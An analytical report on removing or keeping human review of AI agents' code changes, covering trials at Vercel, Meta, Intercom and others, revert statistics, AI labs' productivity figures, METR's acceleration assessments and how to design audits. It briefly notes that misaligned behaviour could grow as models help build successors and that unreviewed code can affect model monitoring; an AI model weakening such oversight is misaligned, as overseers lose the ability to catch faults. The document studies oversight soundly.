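3. Low-risk pull requests received automatic approval. High-risk ones still needed a person, and authors could request a review of anything.

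Before starting, the company decided it would end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks of released versions a week, or if the team's feelings about the trial turned negative.

This is a better design than most companies use. Vercel had a baseline to compare the results with, and the silent phase exposed labelling mistakes before they could do damage. Limits set in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result. Staff also traced each rollback to the pull request that caused it.

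| | Before | With auto-approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Pull requests per active author per week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review, large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Rollbacks per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The shorter waits are the most convincing benefit, because removing a required approval removes the wait for it. The 46% rise in pull requests per author is harder to interpret, since Vercel had no comparison team. Merging also shifted towards evenings and weekends. Phamous and colleagues say engineers now merge when the work is done instead of when a reviewer is online, but some may also have been working longer hours.

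Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. Vercel attributes more thorough reviews to the lighter workload. However, each of these pull requests now carried a high-risk warning, which alone could have prompted the concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with barely a look hardly changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

According to Vercel, 58% of the repository's pull requests now merge without a human reviewer. In the trial, 671 of the 1,184 low-risk changes (57%) skipped human review. The share of all changes that skipped it must have been lower, because every high-risk change required a human reviewer.

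### What zero reverts can show

Developers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed low-risk changes and 2 (0.39%) of the 513 reviewed ones. Phamous and colleagues write that skipping review "made no measurable difference". That is correct, but the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large difference.

If a proportion *p* of changes is normally reverted, the chance of seeing no reverts in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the 671 unreviewed changes had the same 0.39% revert rate as the reviewed ones, the chance of seeing no reverts would be (1 − 0.0039)^671, or about 7%, so zero reverts is a little lucky but not remarkable.

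Vercel calculated the highest rate that was reasonably consistent with its result, using a method called the Wilson interval. When there are no reverts, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / (671 + 3.84) ≈ 0.0057

The true revert rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.6%. This is reassuring for a company that only wants to know whether reverts would become common among changes like these.

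The trial provides much less evidence about the effect of review, because the revert rate for reviewed changes is also uncertain. With 2 reverts in 513 reviewed changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.4%. If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time (513/1,184 × 512/1,183). An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the unreviewed rate to the reviewed rate runs from zero to about four, so skipping review could have prevented reverts, changed nothing, or made them up to about four times as common.

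A standard formula gives the number of changes needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a doubling from 0.39% to 0.78%, the trial would have needed about 6,000 changes per group. At 400 pull requests a week, Vercel would have taken 30 weeks to collect both groups, even if every change had been low risk.

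An increase in a more common outcome would have been much easier to detect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of agents' merges needed a verified fix within 30 days. By the same formula, about 600 changes per group, close to the number Vercel had, would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Low-risk changes probably need fewer fixes, so the number required would be higher. Somebody would also have to check what each fix corrected.

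The stopping limit was also far too loose for low-risk changes. Exceeding 5.1% would have taken 35 reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes, a rate about 13 times that of the reviewed changes. If skipping review had made reverts ten times as common, there would have been about 26 reverts and the trial would have continued. The limit was high because Vercel based it on the revert rate for all its pull requests, including risky ones. If Vercel also checked the limit against all pull requests, even more of the unreviewed changes would have had to be reverted to reach it.

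Phamous and colleagues also mention a much stricter safety threshold of 1% for the upper end of the interval. Two reverts among the 671 changes would have exceeded it, raising the upper end to about 1.1%. But they mention it only alongside the results and do not list it among the limits set in advance.

Small trials are least informative about rare, serious failures. Suppose one unreviewed change in 5,000 exposes customers' data. A trial with 671 changes has only a 13% chance of including at least one such failure. But if 58% of 400 weekly pull requests skip review, the repository accepts about 12,000 unreviewed changes a year, and the company can expect two or three exposures.

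### How the comparison could mislead

Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes its control group, but they were reviewed because someone chose to give or request a review. If developers asked for a second opinion when they were unsure, the reviewed changes were harder, and their revert rate could be higher even if review was preventing faults. The bias could also go the other way, because some teams preferred to keep their habit of reviewing and may have been more careful in general. Vercel could have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which low-risk changes still needed a reviewer.

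A revert count leaves out faults that developers patch, so the rate at which Vercel's reviewers asked for changes gives a better idea of what review would have added. They did so on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If the same rate applied to the 671 merged without review, reviewers would have asked for changes on about six of them. If the 0.9% is a share of all low-risk pull requests, including those nobody reviewed, the estimate rises to about 14. Those changes may have been trivial, but the revert count doesn't show whether they were.

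The policy's safety also depends on accurate labels. Vercel's model labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so 7% to 8% of them could have merged without review. The model labels a change as low risk when it finds no evidence of danger in the code, so it could easily miss a flaw like the one in the online shop's order page.

One case in the trial favours Vercel's approach. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled the change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it anyway.

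### A much larger record at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) has far more data. It describes RADAR, a system that had merged 331,720 changes. RADAR applies fixed rules, then a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, then an AI reviewer that must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

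There are too many changes for luck to explain the difference, but selection can explain much of it. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then contain the remaining 40% of the incident-causing ones. The flagged group's incident rate would be (0.6 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.9) = 13.5 times the other group's, even if every change received the same review. RADAR adds further rules and an AI check to this sorting.

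The record is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but it doesn't show whether human review would have made those changes safer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random and that developers can fix a fault without recording an incident.

The most relevant evidence is in a footnote, which reports that experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This addresses what review would have added, which a comparison of rates can't do. Hindsight usually makes a fault look easier to catch than it was, which makes the experts' conclusion more persuasive. However, they were presumably judging their own employer's system.

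Meta also kept several controls that a company quoting its results might leave out. An agent's standard task, such as removing unused code, qualifies to skip review only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and a daily limit applies to how many of its changes can merge without review. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. Adams and colleagues think little knowledge has been lost so far, because these changes differ from the ones people usually review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more.

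### What Intercom's revert rates compare

Intercom, which makes customer-support software, reports that AI approves 19.2% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. In Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the company says it began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had no reverts. By the formula used for Vercel, that result is consistent with a revert rate of up to about 3.7%. Intercom then reports much more striking figures:

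| Revert rate | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Server code | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Code for the user interface | 0.22% | 2.00% |

The company presents this as evidence that its AI reviewer's standards are at least as high as people's. But the table compares code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. According to Fin's *2×*, a post by Intercom's technology chief, Darragh Curran, 93.6% of pull requests were "agent-driven". He explained in a reply to a reader on Fin's site that this means an engineer describes the problem and the agent writes all the code.

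Out of every 1,000 pull requests, agents wrote about 936 and AI approved about 192. Even if agents had written all 192, the other 744 still needed a person's approval. If the low revert rates cover the same period, people reviewed at least 79% of the AI-written changes included in those rates. The figures could just as well support a policy of letting agents write the code and people approve it.

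People wrote only about 64 of every 1,000 pull requests. At a company that tells its engineers to use agents for everything, people probably write code themselves mainly when an agent has failed or the work is unusually delicate. A high revert rate for those changes wouldn't show that people are worse programmers than agents.

Curran reports that Intercom started auto-approval with its lowest-risk changes, such as removing old feature switches, and that 86% of the auto-approved pull requests changed 20 lines or fewer. Such changes would likely have few reverts whether a person or AI approved them. Intercom aimed for AI to approve more than half of all pull requests by the end of April 2026, which would require auto-approving larger or riskier changes than those in its early results.

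Intercom also reports that downtime caused by faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. The fall took place over 11 months, but Intercom had been auto-approving changes for only a few weeks, so something else must explain most of it. In *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, Rousseau (2026) credits Intercom's ability to detect and reverse faults in running software. This is plausible because code reaches users about 12 minutes after it merges, and Intercom expects whoever ships a change to watch it and be ready to roll it back.

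Other companies are already relying on Intercom's revert rates. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) cites the tenfold difference while explaining why the backup company Rewind built a similar system. Rewind had no reverts of AI-approved changes, but its results cover only two weeks, and the system's approvals counted in only one of them. The system approved about 40% of changes, which was more than expected because many were one-line version updates. Rewind still requires a person to merge any change written by an agent, which preserves some accountability.

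### Safeguards that lasted a few weeks

The software consultancy Atomic Object has published a less favourable account by a developer on a client's team that made human review optional. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, written within a week of the change, lists what the team had agreed. Everyone would still hear about every pull request. A person would always review changes to the data model and to the interfaces that other software depends on. Developers would decide whether their other significant changes needed a reviewer, and the team would improve its unreliable automated tests.

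A couple of months later, the same developer reported in Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* that the team had abandoned most of this within a few weeks. People stopped sharing pull requests and requesting reviews, even for the changes they had agreed were risky. Under pressure to deliver, nobody made time for the tests either.

The AI reviewer was good at finding bugs and, when tasks were clearly described, at checking that the code met them. It didn't suggest better designs or point out that someone had already solved the same problem elsewhere. The online shop ended up with four versions of its code for formatting dates, and a human reviewer who knew the shop's code might have pointed out the existing version before others were written. The developer also found it harder to help colleagues without seeing what they were working on, and extra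 meetings only partly made up for this.

This is one person's account, with no counts of defects, but it describes a risk that couldn't have shown up in Vercel's trial. Vercel built its rules into the merge process, so a busy engineer couldn't forget to request a review of a high-risk change. At Atomic Object's client, the rules depended on people choosing to do extra work under a deadline. When a trial's safeguards are only written down, people can stop following them within a month, even if the trial looked sound at the start. Its results are therefore hard to interpret unless someone checks whether people are still following the rules.

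The developer later found optional review more manageable on a smaller team whose members worked in one place and trusted each other. This fits an argument by Patrick Debois, a well-known figure in software operations, reported in InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics*. He thinks pull requests suit open-source projects, where strangers have to earn trust, but are hard to justify in a team that already shares its goals and context. The remote team at Atomic Object's client shared a goal but had relied on review to maintain shared context.

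### Limiting damage instead of size

Rootly, which sells incident management software, has kept its reviewers but changed what they look for. For two years it limited pull requests to a couple of hundred lines. Agents tended to produce a whole feature at once, and when engineers made them split it up, reviewers had to read several pull requests together to understand any of them. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* describes the replacement, a risk label based on what would happen if the change were faulty.

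Under this system, a 3,000-line feature can be low risk if it is switched off when it merges and the company turns it on for its own staff first. A 12-line change to a database table with 50 million rows is high risk because it could affect every customer immediately. Staff turn on significant features for themselves, then for a few customers, then for 10%, then for everyone. Each pull request must include a plan for undoing it and an explanation, written by a person, of why the change is needed, even if an agent wrote the code.

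Intercom took the opposite approach to size. Its AI reviewer rejects large pull requests and tells engineers to break them up. Neither company has published a comparison showing which rule works better. A team could use both, because small changes are easier for a reviewer to understand and gradual release limits how many customers encounter a fault the reviewer missed.

Rousseau, Rootly's technology chief, believes the most damaging faults now come from correct code applied in the wrong place. In his example, an agent helping to move Rootly's feature flags to a new provider changed the wrong flag in the wrong system. The code was correct and the tests passed, so he thinks no reviewer would have noticed. He wants companies to invest in detecting faults and reversing them automatically, which is the kind of work Rootly's products support. He writes of Rootly's own attempt, "I won't claim it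 works yet."

His example also shows that this approach depends on noticing when something is wrong. A team can reverse a change in seconds once it knows about the problem, but the wrong switch left a feature broken for hours before anyone noticed. This happened only in a test environment that customers don't use.

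## How AI developers use output figures about their own agents

The companies that build coding agents also use them to write their own software, and some publish how much code the agents produce. These figures contain little information about how that code is reviewed, but other companies might still take them as a sign that they can safely review less, since the developers presumably know their agents best. Safety evaluators treat the figures as evidence that AI research is speeding up, which is a reason for more safeguards.

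### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* responded to an earlier claim of 90%. It estimated that the share of merged lines was more like 50%, and that 90% was nearer the truth only if the count included single-use scripts.

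The eightfold increase is in lines of code, not pull requests, so it rises if agents use more lines for the same job. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. The word "typical" is also doubtful, because the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day, and two of them now merge 3,600 each. The average has risen eightfold, although the other eight engineers' output has not changed.

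The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what each engineer used to merge in total, even though people at the company now type very little. Anthropic explains that its system fails to recognise some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes files generated by other programs. Some of the eightfold increase may therefore come from files that neither a person nor Claude wrote.

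Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Testing AI review on old bugs

The most relevant result for decisions about review comes from Anthropic, where a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

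This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, because every one of those bugs had got past the existing checks. It is much weaker evidence for removing people, because the retrospective test left out the bugs that people had already stopped. Suppose developers write 100 serious bugs, human reviewers catch 70, and the other 30 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the 30 reduces the number of incidents to 20. If the company then drops human review and the AI catches a third of all 100, there will be 67 incidents. To get back to 30, the AI would have to catch 60 of the 70 bugs that people used to catch, as well as 10 of the 30 they missed.

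The company's other evidence on quality is weaker. Many of its staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, so it may have missed faults that the two models share.

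### When the same figure is a warning

A large rise in output supports the complaint that human reviewers are delaying finished work. It can also be a sign that AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. Anthropic warns that as models help to build their successors, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour their developers did not intend) could become more frequent and harder to understand. It says securing and monitoring models would then matter much more. Some of the code an AI developer merges is used to train or monitor its next model, so a defect that reviewers miss can affect that model's training or monitoring.

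Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. When the company released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the acceleration in progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its February risk report, it had accepted that its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its models could not automate research.

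A company can review fewer routine changes and add safeguards elsewhere without contradicting itself. However, it has a reason to describe its productivity gain as large when it wants to relax review and as small when it wants to stay under a safety threshold. Both descriptions can be accurate, because merged code and overall research progress are different quantities. But if a company discounts its line count for wordy or unimportant code when it assesses risk, it should apply the same discount when it argues for less review.

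### From merged code to research speed

In a note METR published in July, Kwa (2026) tried to use the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some METR colleagues disagree with it.

The calculation starts with a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

*Y* = *C*^*b* × *N*^(1 − *b*)

Kwa estimates how much research output grows when AI increases the amount of code eightfold. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that AI helps only with code. The amount of everything else researchers do, such as thinking and writing, then stays the same. Output grows by the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding, which is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. On this estimate, AI is as useful as having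 every researcher work 2.83 times as fast.

This formula fixes the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily code can stand in for other work. Kwa then used a more general formula in which the elasticity can vary, of the same type that Demirer and colleagues used for software production, and got nearly the same answer.

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
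|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move most of their time away from coding once it becomes quick. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

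Kwa's model gives a different result with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production. Researchers would code about 270 times as fast as before and spend only 1.5% of their time on it, and Kwa already considers 3.5% implausibly low. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, and work at Anthropic may be less constrained than the work in Demirer and colleagues' data. Another possibility is that much of the additional code is worth less than the old code.

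The estimate depends on Kwa's assumption that a line merged in 2026 is on average as good and as concise as one from before 2025. In the simple formula, the speed-up falls below 2 if quality-adjusted code output has grown less than fourfold, so the conclusion fails if the average new line is worth less than half an old one.

Kwa tests the assumption in several ways. If AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, the estimated speed-up falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. To account for AI writing wordier code, he uses data from METR's developer trial on ten developers who had completed tasks with and without AI. They added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the estimated speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08.

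Some of the code may also be concise but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and a full reworking of a project's statistical methods just to check one result. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks AI-written code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and Rush writes that in this case "the argument falls apart". The simple formula would then give a speed-up of only about 1.6.

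Another assumption in the model is that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. A reader replying to Kwa on the forum LessWrong suggested that this may amount to assuming that researchers write no wasted code. Kwa accepts that people may write more code with AI because it is fun, but his central estimate is still about 2.5. He argues that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and he says the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones.

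Kwa makes one exception, which is that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it. A company that cuts review might therefore see its line count rise only because of bloat, and mistake the increase for a productivity gain.

Even if researchers work 2.83 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates an overall speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times. To double the overall pace with the same computing power, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. Under the simple formula, that would take about 12 times as much code per person as before AI, provided the new code was as good as the old.

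### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

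METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen this answer, so even if every respondent had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was low.

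Five of the 16 initially chose other answers. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model had met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. However, following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the result, as could the survey's wording, which asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

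METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without entirely replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast, and a survey about replacing an employee would not detect this.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR's own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording that let people give any percentage. The same advice would apply to a company that plans to ask its engineers whether human review is still needed.

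### Measuring the pace of progress directly

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They mainly looked at how quickly the company's models were improving, which is closer to the purpose of the research than the amount of code merged. They concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

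Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

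METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), close to Kwa's 1.77. Both estimates are too uncertain for their agreement to be strong evidence, but if either is roughly right, an eightfold rise in merged code can accompany less than a doubling of progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If so, Anthropic's research can keep speeding up without anyone deciding to drop human review. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

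Anthropic's estimate had been close to the threshold for months. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

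In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on progress it expected from future models, not progress observed in current ones.

### Google DeepMind's figures

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* of October 2026, Google said it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

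The 88% figure is more useful than the share of lines written by AI, because an agent can write every line of a change while a person directs it. But it doesn't measure review. A colleague may approve a change without reading it even if the developer steered the agent closely, and a change that an agent made alone may get a careful human review. The remaining 12% could therefore have had more independent checking than the rest, or none.

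About a month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, since AI can help with many parts of the work without yet making the whole process significantly faster, and the situation may have changed since the report. But a lab's chief has a reason to emphasise progress in an interview, whereas a lab that reports acceleration in a safety report can face more scrutiny.

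### What the companies say about reducing review

Anthropic says that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review's share of it rises from a fifth to two-thirds. Even if writing took no time, the whole process would be only five times as fast.

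In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, and expects that people will eventually stop writing code and only review it. The AI reviewer is an additional check. Anthropic doesn't say that it has cut human review, or that higher output would justify doing so. Someone could infer from the bottleneck and the retrospective test that it intends to let more changes merge without a person reading them, but this would be a guess.

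In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that he had shipped 27 pull requests in one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). His count doesn't show how much checking they received. In an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests leave about 18 minutes for each, which isn't long to describe a task and check the result, but agents can work on several at once and colleagues may have reviewed them.

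When Google announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, it also said that engineers approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's statement does not describe how carefully the engineers read the code.

Other AI developers have openly described merging code without human review. Meta's paper on RADAR describes this policy and supports it with revert and incident rates for changes Meta had sorted by risk, not with the amount of code produced. The OpenAI project that Lopopolo described clearly reduced review before merging, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI applies the same rule to the rest of its code.

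## Setting the conditions for reducing or restoring review

Before a company stops reviewing some of its agents' changes, it needs to decide which changes will skip review, what it will measure, and what results would count as bad. Otherwise it can't judge the outcome fairly, because once merges have risen and engineers are used to shorter waits, almost any number of faults can seem acceptable.

### Naming the changes

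"Less oversight of agents" is too vague to test. The online shop could instead decide that, from 1 March, an agent's change to text or styling on its public pages can merge without human approval if the tests pass and automated review finds no problems. Changes to logins, orders and payments would still need human approval.

Someone other than the person waiting to merge should also decide which changes fit the description. Stark writes that Ona, a vendor of automated code review, does not let engineers classify their own changes as low risk. Meta uses a predicted risk score, with a different limit for each source of changes. Adams and colleagues explain that changes from standard automated tasks on an approved list can skip review if they fall in the less risky half of all changes. Changes from other automated sources must be in the lowest-risk 20%, and changes written by people must be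 in the lowest-risk 5% by default. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own limits.

### When a review is worth its cost

The company can roughly compare costs before it chooses the changes. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, so each review costs $40. If review catches one harmful defect in every 200 changes, the company spends 200 × $40 = $8,000 for each defect caught. Removing review saves money only if those defects would have caused less than $8,000 of harm on average.

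The answer depends heavily on what the code does. A styling fault that puts a button in the wrong place might cost $300 to notice and repair, while a payments fault that charges customers twice might cost $60,000 in refunds, support and lost business. The table also includes an internal sales report, where a fault could lead the shop to order the wrong stock. All figures are invented.

| | Styling | Sales report | Payments |
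|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm from a defect that review would catch | $300 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Harm prevented per $40 review | $1.50 | $60 | $300 |
| The same, if automated review already catches half | $0.75 | $30 | $150 |

With or without automated review, human review is worth $40 for payments changes but not for styling changes. Automated review changes the answer only for the sales report. It already catches half the defects there, so a person finds one defect in every 400 changes. Each catch therefore costs $16,000, more than the $12,000 of harm it prevents.

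This assumes that the half of defects automated review catches would cost as much, on average, as the half it misses. Suppose instead that half the payments defects would cost $2,000 each and the other half $118,000, which still averages $60,000. If automated review catches only the $2,000 defects, human review still prevents $118,000 / 400 = $295 of harm per change, almost as much as before. A company therefore needs to know which defects its AI reviewer finds as well as how many.

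The average can also mislead if it leaves out rare disasters. If 99 defects would cost $500 each and one would cost $1 million, the average is about $10,500, so review at $8,000 per catch is worth keeping. Without the $1 million defect, the average is $500, and review would appear to cost more than it saves.

The catch rate is also hard to estimate. A company that finds five harmful defects in 1,000 reviews would estimate a catch rate of one in 200, but with so few catches the 95% interval runs from about one in 620 to one in 86. The break-even point could therefore be between about $3,400 and $25,000. That range is narrow enough to decide about styling and payments, but not about the sales report.

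The calculation also leaves out the cost of waiting for a reviewer, which favours removing review. If each wait costs another $10 in lost time, the break-even point rises to $10,000. Reviewers also learn about the code, which is a reason to keep them. Few companies could put a price on that knowledge, but they can check that two people still understand each important part of the code.

### Recording a baseline

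A company can find its catch rate by asking reviewers to mark each requested change that would have prevented harm to users, then having someone else check a sample of those marks. It should also check that review hadn't already declined before the baseline period.

During a two-week baseline, Ona's staff looked for pull requests on which the AI reviewer had commented or approved and the human reviewer had added nothing except approval. These were mostly small changes with passing tests that didn't touch infrastructure or sensitive code. This is a quick and easy way to find candidates for reduced review, but a reviewer may add nothing because they didn't read the change. Two weeks is also too short to measure rare catches. If review prevents one harmful defect in 200 changes and a team merges 50 changes a week, the team has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no catches in two weeks.

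Stark also reports that engineers accepted 88% of the AI reviewer's comments, and asks whether the AI reviewer could therefore approve some changes without human review. But the acceptance rate doesn't show how many faults the AI reviewer missed, which matters more when nobody else checks the code.

The company can then record throughput alongside measures that would reveal the main ways in which a rise in merges can mislead.

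| Measure | What to record | Warning sign while merges rise |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Tasks closed and features released | Little or no increase |
| Review depth | Substantive reviews and silent approvals, separately for changes the rule covers and those it doesn't | Fewer substantive reviews of changes that still need a person |
| Escaped defects | Incidents and verified follow-up fixes, assigned to the month of the faulty merge | A rising number, even at a constant rate |
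| Security findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities per 100 changes, and the total not yet fixed | A growing total |
| Churn | The share of merged lines rewritten within a set number of weeks, with a sample read for reasons | More rewriting to correct mistakes |

The review-depth row includes changes outside the rule because habits can spread to riskier changes, as they did at Atomic Object's client.

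The company could also keep human review for a randomly chosen fifth of the covered changes. This would provide a comparison group, and some engineers would continue to read that part of the code.

### How long to wait for slow harms

The time it took to find past faults is a good guide to the waiting period. Suppose that of the shop's last 40 serious faults, 30 were found within a month of merging, six more within three months, and four later. A one-month trial would miss a quarter of such faults and a three-month trial a tenth.

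Some faults take longer than three months to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's initial report on an outage that disrupted Outlook and Teams on 13 November 2026. In July, Microsoft had released a fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365 with a bug that could make them stop responding under a certain type of load. Even if Microsoft released the fix on the last day of July, a 90-day waiting period would have ended two weeks before the outage. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, so the case is evidence about how long faults can stay hidden, not about agents or the removal of review.

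The shop's waiting period should include the events likely to expose faults in its code. For payments, these might be a big sale and the end of the financial year. For delivery dates, they include the weeks when the clocks change. A month may be enough for styling, because customers see most styling faults immediately.

The company needs to wait for the trial to finish only if it wants to extend the rule to more changes. If harm appears on the second day, the company has no reason to finish the trial before acting.

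### Auditing unreviewed merges

A company that waits for faults to surface learns only about the ones somebody notices. A random audit can find others, such as a missing permission check, years before anyone exploits them. The company picks some of the unreviewed merges by chance, and an engineer who didn't work on them reads each one as carefully as they would a risky change.

If 1% of unreviewed merges contained a serious fault, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if an audit of 300 random merges finds no serious faults, the true rate is below roughly 1% with 95% confidence. For any audit that finds none, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of merges audited. If the audit of 300 finds one serious fault, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

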